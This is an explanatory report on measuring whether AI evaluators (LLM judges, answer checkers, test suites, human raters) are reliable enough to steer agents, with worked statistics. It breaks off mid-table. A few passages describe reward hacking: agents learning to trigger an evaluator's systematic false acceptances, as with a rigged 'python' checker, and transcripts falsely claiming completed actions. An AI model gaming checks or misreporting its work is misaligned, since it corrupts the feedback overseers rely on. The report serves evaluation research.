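# How to judge whether an AI evaluator's feedback is reliable enough to steer an agent

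## What evaluators do and which of their errors matter

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database and acting on the results. An evaluator is anything that scores or comments on the agent's work: a person, another model, a program, or the agent itself. Agents produce far more work than people can read, and the methods for improving them need verdicts on thousands of attempts at a time, so developers use automatic evaluators for most of the checking. All evaluators make mistakes, and anyone who relies on one when correcting, training or releasing an agent inherits its mistakes. Which mistakes do harm depends a good deal on how the verdict is used.

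### The kinds of evaluator

Human judgement is the oldest form of evaluation and still the usual reference standard, meaning that developers treat human labels as correct when they check another evaluator. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes its drawbacks. People are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other.

A program check applies a fixed rule. It may run a test suite against new code, compare a final answer with an answer key, or query a database to see whether it contains the flight the agent claims to have booked. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends such checks wherever the task allows them, because they are fast, cheap and reproducible. But they are brittle. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, partly because the grader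 marked "96.12" as wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the grading bugs and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%.

In this report, a judge is a language model that reads an output, usually with a written rubric, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. Judges can handle essays, plans and conversations, where no fixed rule would work. Most have access only to the text they are given, which is a limitation with agents because a transcript can end with "your flight has been booked" when no booking exists. You et al. therefore distinguish a newer kind of judge that gathers evidence before deciding, by rerunning code, opening files or looking up sources.

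A learned reward model is a network that developers train on human preferences or labelled outputs to give new outputs a numerical score. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), in its review of model-based checking, distinguishes reward models that score only the finished answer from those that score each step.

Finally, the agent can check its own work by writing and running tests or rereading its files. This takes little effort, and agents almost always do it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on 89 command-line tasks and found that agents with a complete solution checked it in 99.5% of cases, although the basic instructions did not ask them to.

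### Four uses of a verdict

The first use of an evaluator's feedback is correction during a task. The evaluator finds a fault, and the agent revises its work before handing it over. The second is selection, where the agent makes several attempts at one task and the evaluator picks the one to keep. Filtering a dataset is selection on a larger scale. The third is training, where the feedback changes the policy, the model or agent whose behaviour the developer wants to alter. The fourth is release, where a developer compares the scores of an agent's old and new versions on the same tasks to decide whether the new one should replace the old.

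Training needs a little more explanation, because the route from a score to a changed model is not obvious. In reinforcement learning the model improves by trying things and receiving rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of a common method into four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. The evaluator scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each one and divides by the spread of the scores.
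4. It then adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result become less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and the evaluator passes one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passed answer gets about +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. These numbers depend only on the evaluator's scores. If the passed answer was wrong and one of the failed answers was right, they would be the same, and the model would move towards the wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect evaluators in training, says that this method amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts.

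### One judge, 1,000 attempts

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a set of tasks, and a judge accepts or rejects each attempt. According to a trusted reference standard, 300 of the attempts are correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong attempts | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are good, here 30%. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator passes, here 280 out of 700, or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it fails, here 30 out of 300, or 10%. Discrimination, written J, is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates, so this judge has a J of 0.5. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. An evaluator with a J of 0 accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate, and one with a negative J accepts bad outputs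 at a higher rate than good ones. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed the measure for medical tests in 1950, and many papers call it Youden's index.

J is more informative than plain accuracy. This judge gives the right verdict on 690 of the 1,000 attempts, or 69%. A judge that rejected every attempt would be right on 700, or 70%, but its J would be 0.

All of these rates describe how the judge behaves when the truth is already known, but someone using the judge has only its verdict and needs to know how likely that verdict is to be right. *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, an overview written for medical laboratories, points out that a clinician likewise wants the chance that a patient with a positive test is ill, which the standard error rates do not give. For the judge, this can be read from the columns of the table. Of its 450 rejections, 420 (93%) are right, so they deserve belief.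 Of its 550 acceptances, only 270 (49%) are right, which makes them about as reliable as a coin toss.

The judge's leniency and the low base rate of correct attempts produce this gap. The judge accepts 90% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by only 90/40, or 2.25. It rejects 10% of correct attempts and 60% of wrong ones, so a rejection divides those odds by six. The odds are 3 to 7 before the verdict, so an acceptance raises them only to about even.

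Real self-checks give results close to those in the invented example. Luo and colleagues rebuilt each agent's first complete solution in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it to see whether the agent's own conclusion was right. On average, 32% of first solutions were correct. The agents accepted 90% of the correct ones and caught 61% of the wrong ones. When an agent reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but when it found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

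### Why the base rate matters

If the judge keeps its two error rates and only the agent changes, its verdicts change in value.

| Base rate | Acceptances that are right | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 99% |
| 30% | 49% | 93% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% |

With a strong agent, then, a pass from the judge is good evidence that the work is correct, but a fail is only mediocre evidence that it is wrong. Two of Luo and colleagues' agents show the effect in real data. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model than GPT-5.5, was the better checker of its own work. It caught 70% of its errors, against 50% for GPT-5.5, and had a J of about 0.62, against 0.41. Yet when GPT-5.5 passed its own work, it was right 64% of the time, while Qwen3.5-9B was right only 30% of the time, because 49% of GPT-5.5's solutions were correct to begin with, compared with 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

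Where bad outputs are rare, it is the rejections that become worthless. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. GPT-5.1, working without any database, caught 84% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 41% of the good ones. On the main test set, where a little over half of the references are bad, about 71% of its flags are right. If only 2% of references are bad, which is nearer to what a conference might face, 4% of its flags are right, and an editor would go through some 24 false alarms for each real catch. (Kim and colleagues call a wrongly flagged reference a "false positive"; papers on training use that term for a wrongly accepted answer. It is worth checking which one an author means.)

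The designers of evaluator benchmarks often choose the base rate, which is the share of items that are correct. VerifyBench pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect response, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes, so exactly half of its items are correct. In its harder version, 29% are. A figure such as "90% of this judge's acceptances are right" depends on the base rate, so it is a poor guide to the judge's performance on other data. The two error rates carry over better to new data, and medical statisticians usually treat them as stable properties of a test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* does. That assumption is less safe for AI evaluators. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that a model checking software patches was more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones, and that forecasts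 using a separate error rate for each problem had about half the error of forecasts using one pooled rate. A new agent or a new mix of tasks can therefore change the error rates as well as the base rate.

### Why the use and the costs matter

Suppose the 1,000 attempts are software patches. If the judge's complaints go back to the agent for correction, they are useful, because 420 of the 450 are justified, although the judge also accepts 280 wrong patches. The judge helps somewhat with selection, since a patch drawn from those it accepts is correct 49% of the time instead of 30%. In training, a J of 0.5 still pushes the policy in the right direction, provided the errors are random. In a release decision, the judge understates real differences. The share it accepts equals the false acceptance rate plus J times the base rate, so when an agent improves from 30% to 40% correct, its acceptance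 rate rises by only half as much, from 55% to 60%. Worse, a new version that is still only 30% correct would reach 62% if its writing style raised the judge's false acceptance rate from 40% to 50%.

Even within one use, the harm done by each kind of error can reverse the decision about whether to rely on the judge. If a reviewer reads every accepted patch before it goes live, the judge saves her from reading 450 patches and loses only 30 good ones, which most teams would accept. If accepted patches go live unread, and one bad patch does as much harm as ten good ones do good, the same judge is unacceptable.

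J depends only on the sum of the two error rates, so it doesn't show which kind of error an evaluator makes more often. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), on agents that improve themselves without supervision, compares two evaluators with nearly equal J. A judge had a false acceptance rate of 0.10 and a false rejection rate of 0.21, while a check that compared the agent's actions with a reference had rates of 0.21 and 0.12. With only 20 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. Even so, an evaluator with fewer false acceptances is safer for deciding whether to keep a new version of the agent, because only a false acceptance lets a worse version through.

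Choosing a passing score by maximising J also implicitly sets how much each error counts relative to the other, as Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. In the running example, one percentage point of false rejection is 3 attempts and one point of false acceptance is 7. J weights the two points equally, so losing 3 good attempts counts the same as accepting 7 bad ones. That weighting might suit a brainstorming tool, but few people would choose it for a release gate. One false rejection counts the same as one false acceptance only when the base rate is one half.

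An evaluator that errs mostly in one direction is sometimes preferable. *D3-Gym* (2026), which presents a collection of scientific programming tasks, used a judge to filter out bad tasks, and one author tested the judge by labelling 52 outputs by hand. The judge disagreed with the human labels four times, each time rejecting an output the human had accepted. The paper calls this bias desirable for filtering, which is reasonable because losing a few good tasks does little harm. If the same judge were used to correct an agent, it would send the agent to repair about one in eight of its good outputs.

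We can judge whether an evaluator is reliable only after specifying how its feedback will be used, the base rate, and how much harm each kind of error would do.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Error rates don't show which outputs the evaluator gets wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error does not depend on any feature of the output except whether it is good or bad. A systematic error depends on some other feature, such as length, format or a keyword. For example, a checker that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" every time the answer key has "1/2".

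An exploitable error is a systematic false acceptance that the agent can learn to trigger. For example, if a judge passes any response that opens with a confident summary, the agent can learn to open every response that way. If the tests for one task are too weak, they will also systematically accept wrong answers, but this error is not exploitable because the agent does not choose its tasks and cannot spread the fault to other tasks.

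In the running example, the 280 false acceptances could be scattered among the 700 wrong attempts, or they could be exactly the 280 that opened with a confident summary. J is 0.5 in both cases. The difference hardly matters for a single round of filtering, but it can matter a great deal in training. When Egashira and colleagues rigged an arithmetic checker to pass any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number at the end.

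## Choosing the reference standard, and how far human evaluators can be trusted

Calculating the error rates in the running example requires knowing which of the 1,000 attempts were really correct. But developers can only check an evaluator against another source of verdicts, and that source makes mistakes too. Suppose the judge were perfect and the reference labels were wrong on a random 10% of attempts. The labels would then mark 340 attempts as correct, of which 70 were actually wrong. The judge would rightly reject those 70, and a developer comparing the two would conclude that it rejects 21% of correct attempts. Its J would appear to be 0.75 instead of 1, entirely because of errors in the labels.

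There are five common candidates for a reference standard.

| Reference | What it can establish | Usual faults |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verdicts | Whether a qualified person finds the work sound | Experts are expensive and may hold different standards |
| Crowd ratings | What many people like or accept | Raters miss technical faults and may have no real opinion |
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches a stored one | The key may be wrong, or the matching rule too rigid |
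| Test suite | Whether code behaves as expected on chosen inputs | Some behaviour goes untested, and some tests are too specific |
| Recorded state of an external system | Whether an action took place | The action may not be the one the user wanted |

The best reference standard is usually whatever is closest to the result the user wanted. For a refund, that is the payment record. But the record shows only that the agent issued a refund, so a person or a written policy is still needed to determine whether the customer was entitled to one. The agent must also have no way to influence the record. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies of how researchers check software fixes, describes an early set-up in which the program under repair, an interpreter for the language PHP, helped judge its own tests.

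Much agent work leaves no such record. People have to judge whether a report is useful or a reply is safe, and their labels then become the standard for everything else.

### Why two reviewers give different answers

Two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer for several reasons. One may have misread the answer or clicked the wrong button. One may not know enough to notice a fault, which is a growing risk as models trained on people's approval get better at winning it. Both may understand the answer but want different things from it. Or one may have had no opinion until they had to fill in the form.

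Collecting extra labels works well only for correcting occasional mistakes. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time. But if reviewers lack the expertise to spot a fault, adding more reviewers like them won't help. When reviewers disagree because they want different things, more labels measure the disagreement more precisely but don't resolve it.

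Showing the same person the same item twice helps to tell these causes apart. Someone who slipped, or who has no settled opinion, will often answer differently the second time, and a reviewer who does so is a poor reference. Someone with a firm view will repeat it, but so will someone who is consistently mistaken. Consistency therefore isn't enough to make a reviewer a good reference, because only a test or a better-informed reviewer can distinguish those two.

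### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

Survey researchers have studied such answers since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in the human ratings that developers use to train reward models. They chose two public datasets in which the same person had rated similar items. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a request is, from 0 to 100.

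The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts and called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because four of its seven pairs differ in ways that ought to affect the score, such as the age of a child at risk. The other three pairs give cleaner evidence because they make the same request in different words. On those, 29% of annotators' paired scores were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 apart. One person scored a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

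PRISM also examined 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. It attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, 14 to a preference made up on the spot, 4 to misreading or confusion, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers assigned the causes by interpreting the content, so others might classify the cases differently.

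In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency skewed scores downward and did not average out. The researchers measured each annotator's consistency by dividing the variance of their scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance of random sets of their scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers then simulated panels of five people, a typical size for training data, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

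The 18.6% figure appears to be two counts added together. The paper's appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when the panels come from the consistent half and 11 when they come from the inconsistent half, out of 150 prompts in PluriHarms. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators would then account for flips in only about 11% of prompts. The paper gives no comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would also flip some labels. The ratio can also mislead, since a careful annotator who scores mild and grave requests in one theme very differently will look inconsistent. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of annotators changes the labels, but weaker evidence that the consistent annotators are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

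The researchers found that the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention does not fully explain it. They also found no way to screen for it in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it.

### When experts disagree on principle

Experts are less likely to make mistakes out of ignorance, but they may still disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies that four language models had written to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric and practising together. Each then scored every reply alone, without knowing which model had written it, on eight five-point scales that included empathy, correctness and likelihood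 of harm.

The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging their scores raised the range only to between 0.22 and 0.56. They disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where a bad reply could do the most harm, and least about replies on ADHD.

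The worst scale was boundaries, which asked how clearly a reply set out the limits of a chatbot. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

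Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, because one of the psychiatrists would have to abandon a defensible clinical position. They are probably right about the underlying disagreement, but part of the problem is that the scale combines two questions. All three would probably agree on whether the reply says that it comes from an AI, while whether it ought to say so is a decision for whoever runs the service. Asking the two questions separately would turn much of the disagreement on this scale into one explicit choice.

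The study has only three raters, and each scored a reply only once, so it can't show how often a rater would have scored the same reply differently a second time. Scoring mistakes could hardly produce a pattern like 163 out of 170, but the low agreement on the other scales could have several causes.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A common way of dealing with uneven annotators is to estimate how reliable each one is and give the better ones more weight. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to comparisons in which an annotator prefers one of two answers or calls a tie. Each annotator has a table of probabilities, in which the entry C(t, k) is the chance that this person gives label k when the true label is t. Since nobody knows the true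 labels, the program estimates them together with the tables:

1. It starts with a guess at the true label of each comparison, such as the majority vote.
2. It compares each annotator's labels with the current guesses to fill in that person's table.
3. It recalculates the probability of each possible true label t. This is proportional to the overall share of t in the data, multiplied by C(t, k) for every annotator who labelled the comparison, where k is the label that person gave.
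4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the labels "harmful" and "harmless" are equally common. An annotator who is right 90% of the time labels an item "harmful", and two others who are each right 60% of the time label it "harmless". The odds that the item is harmful are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1, so the method labels it "harmful" despite the majority vote.

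On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the annotators' average reliability was 0.646. The method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, against 12% under simple voting, and the researchers left its ties out of training. Models trained on the reweighted data did better on most measures. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, with one common training method, a Llama model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also needs many labels per person. The lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few items.

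The weakness is in step 2. The program has no true answers to check against, so it in effect measures a person's reliability by their agreement with everyone else's weighted verdict. If most annotators consistently miss the same kind of fault, one who notices it gets a low score. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that each comparison has a single true preference, which the labels reflect imperfectly.

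The psychiatrists do not fit that assumption. The strict psychiatrist gave nearly every reply the same score on the boundaries scale, so the method would treat those labels as almost uninformative and largely ignore them. The dataset would look cleaner, but it would lose that psychiatrist's considered clinical standard.

Using one table per annotator also assumes that a person errs as often on easy items as on hard ones. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that errors depend on the item, because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. They used software that flags suspicious labels to estimate error rates in five public datasets, which ranged from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.8% in SHP. These estimates are rough because the software flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability, and a correct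 label can also get a low probability when people's tastes are hard to predict.

### Whether to combine labels at all

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the statistical case for combining labels. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, supposes that each answer has an unobserved reward r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

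P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A's reward is higher by 1, people choose A about 73% of the time. Any single vote is unreliable, but with enough votes a developer can estimate the 73% and work back to the difference in reward. On this view, someone who chooses A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, not faulty judgment, and a model can learn from that preference.

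Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for real but weak preferences. They object that the labels also include answers with no preference behind them and answers based on some irrelevant feature, such as wording, and that the formula treats all three alike. Purely random answers do limited damage because they pull the estimated difference towards zero without reversing it. Answers based on wording are worse because the reward model can learn to reward the wording. A defender of the formula can add terms for individual annotators and items, as Huang and colleagues do for annotators. Critics can reply that an answer with no information should be left out, and that a more elaborate error term doesn't supply the missing preference.

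A developer can settle much of this dispute for a particular dataset by asking people to judge some items more than once. If they mostly give the same answer again, or waver equally in both directions, averaging is sound. If their answers shift with the wording, or the inconsistent answers lean towards leniency, averaging keeps the error and makes it look more certain than it is. Combined labels are probably fine for a question like "which of these summaries gets the date wrong?" For judgments of harm, neutrality or empathy, anyone who wants to average should have to show that it is sound.

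### Answer keys and matching rules

Programs that check answers don't rely on opinion, and their mistakes are usually repeatable, which makes them easier to find. Rules that match a final answer to a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics such rules accept an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers, and so wrongly reject 7% to 14%. On general science questions, the rules accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

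*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers of mathematical answers. When the checkers passed an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But their recall, the share of correct answers they passed, fell to 0.78 on one hard set of problems. Recall also fell as the models under test became stronger, because the checkers rejected correct answers to complex questions that only those models could solve. A checker that worked well on an older model may therefore understate a newer model's progress.

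A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of software. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

The problem is worse where answers come in many forms. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker accepted only 22% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Lists and free text caused the most trouble. Gemini presumably passed some wrong answers that the checker was right to reject, so the checker's rate of rejecting correct answers is probably below 78%.

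Answer keys contain errors as well. Gupta and Joshi describe a team that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately false labels, but 16.4% of them were correct. The same team found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query. Reading about fifty rejected answers by hand takes little time and would expose any fault this common.

### Test suites

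A test suite has the opposite tendency, because it checks a limited number of behaviours and wrong code can pass. The most closely studied example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported bug in an open-source Python project. The agent doesn't see the tests. Some of them fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the fix didn't break anything else.

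Estimates of how many passing fixes are wrong vary between studies. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 7.8%, averaged over three systems. *TestJack* (2026) audited 805 passing attempts and refuted 7.6%. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined fixes from the top 30 agents and rejected 19.8%. Its method generated plausible but wrong fixes, then added tests to catch them. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

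Harder tests are not always more accurate, though. Wu and colleagues point out that an added test can reject a valid fix if the test's expected result comes from the original developer's code, because that code may do things the task never asked for. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a set of simpler programming problems, only about half of the solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong on inspection. The true share for SWE-bench Verified may well lie between the estimates of 8% and 20%.

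People also find more faults the more they look for them. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, and errors in the program that reads the test results. Within a year, Yu and colleagues had strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. Newer benchmarks have faults too. *TestJack* refuted 29% of passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro and 54% on SWE-Marathon, even though SWE-Marathon's designers had written its checks from scratch.

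Test suites also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious problems. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features outside the description. For example, one task described only one of three faults, but its tests checked that all three were fixed.

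OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty. Three engineers had independently reviewed each task before the benchmark's release. OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after finding that roughly 30% of its tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

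Having a language model write the missing tests may only replace false acceptances with false rejections. In one audit reported in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

### Building a reference set

A developer who needs a reference set can build one in five steps.

1. **Split the verdict into questions.** Use a program or a system record for the questions it can answer, and read a sample of both its acceptances and its rejections. Leave the rest to people.
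2. **Choose labellers who could detect the faults that matter.** For a question about values, recruit people with different approaches. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they begin, so that later readers can see which standard produced which label.
3. **Repeat some items.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They also advise offering an "unsure" option and tracking how often people choose it.
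4. **Match the number of labels to the question.** Three independent labels per item are a reasonable start for factual questions, with more where the three differ. A few agreed items also deserve a second look, since people can share a mistake. Questions of value need more labels on fewer items. If 70% of qualified people would fail a reply, a panel of five will still pass it 16% of the time, so ten or more labels are better.
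5. **Keep every label, with its author and the reason for it.** Mark each item as settled, contested or impossible to judge, and report the evaluator's results on contested items separately. If the intended use requires a single verdict, write down the rule that produces it, such as a majority vote or a veto for any one expert, and who chose that rule.

Disagreement among human reviewers still limits what an evaluator's agreement with them can show. Suppose two reviewers each judge 85% of pass-or-fail items correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other on about 75% of items. A perfect evaluator would agree with either of them on only 85%, so an evaluator that matches one reviewer on 90% must be reproducing some of that reviewer's mistakes. A developer who sees only the agreement figure would prefer this evaluator to the perfect one. Where reviewers differ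 on principle, no evaluator can satisfy them all. A score that matched the strict psychiatrist on those 163 replies would contradict the lenient one on all of them.

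## Measuring a judge against the reference standard

To measure a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts, a developer runs it on the labelled reference set with the same model, prompt and settings that she plans to use later. She counts the good outputs accepted, good outputs rejected, bad outputs accepted and bad outputs rejected. All the usual measures come from these four counts. The set should exclude any items that she looked at while writing the judge's prompt, because she has already adjusted the judge to get those right.

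### Raw agreement and kappa

The figure that developers report most often is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the reference give the same verdict. In the running example it is 69%. Some of that agreement would occur even if the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with quality. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

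The judge accepts 55% of attempts, and 30% of attempts are correct. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the reference labels, both would be "correct" on 0.55 × 0.30 = 16.5% of attempts and both would be "wrong" on 0.45 × 0.70 = 31.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 48%, and kappa is (0.69 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.40. This means the judge's agreement beyond chance is about 40% of the maximum possible. A judge that rejected every attempt would have a kappa and a J of 0.

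Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgments. One of its datasets was MT-Bench, 2,391 comparisons in which human experts picked the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. Every judge's kappa on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51.

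The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement is about one third, so a judge with 85% agreement should have a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw figure excludes comparisons that the experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a better and a worse answer, the average gap was only 10 points, close to the gap expected from chance agreement alone. It helps to check that two agreement figures cover the same items before comparing them.

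Kappa also depends on the base rate. The judge in the running example has a kappa of 0.40 when 30% of attempts are correct. With the same two error rates, it would have a kappa of 0.50 if 80% were correct and 0.11 if 5% were. Kappa helps identify a judge that mostly repeats the most common label, but a judge's kappa on one dataset is a poor predictor of its kappa on another. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, which measures preference, and 20th on JudgeBench, which measures whether an answer is correct.

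A judge's average score across several questions can hide poor performance on one of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but the figures for individual judges and criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found a similar spread on 292 runs by web agents. All of its judges were good at detecting when an agent was repeating itself but poor at detecting unwanted side effects, so a developer who cares about side effects needs to measure the judge's performance on them separately.

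Comparing scores on a scale takes more than one statistic, because a judge that marks every essay two points too low still has a perfect correlation with the human marks. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports correlation to check the ranking, the average size of the error to check strictness, and kappa at the pass mark to check pass/fail decisions.

### Repeatability and validity

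Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same verdict on the same item when run again, and validity is whether its verdicts are right. Like human reviewers, judges can be consistently wrong.

Norman and colleagues showed judges the same pairs of answers several times and in both orders, and found that some highly repeatable judges were still biased. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. An unbiased judge would favour each position half the time, and Qwen was 19 percentage points away from that. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

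The settings also make high repeatability easy to get. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word nearly every time. Earlier work they cite found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Low repeatability is more informative because it limits how accurate a judge can be. If two independent runs disagree on 20% of pass-or-fail items, a single run can be right on at most about 89% of all items.

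A judge's agreement with itself is most useful when compared with its agreement with humans. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) ran a GPT-5.5 judge twice on an agent's work on 50 tasks and compared both runs with human verdicts. The two runs had an agreement score of 0.907 with each other, and scores of 0.901 and 0.905 with the human verdicts. The judge differed from the human about as much as it differed from itself, so there was little sign of a large, stable bias on those tasks. If the runs had agreed with each other much more than with the human, the developer would have needed to look for a systematic error. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with response caching turned off, because otherwise the software may return the first answer again.

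### Reporting the two error rates separately

Judges of agents make many mistakes, and judges with the same accuracy can make quite different ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts by agents to carry out tasks on Android phones. Two to four graduate students labelled each attempt as a success or failure and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers tested six judging methods with five models each. Depending on the method and model, the judges mislabelled between 9% and 24% of attempts.

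On the 205 attempts from one source, AndroidWorld, a judge built on GPT-5.2 and one built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B had identical accuracy. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | GPT-5.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts accepted | 4 of 127 (3%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |
| Successful attempts rejected | 19 of 78 (24%) | 5 of 78 (6%) |
| Accuracy | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.77 |
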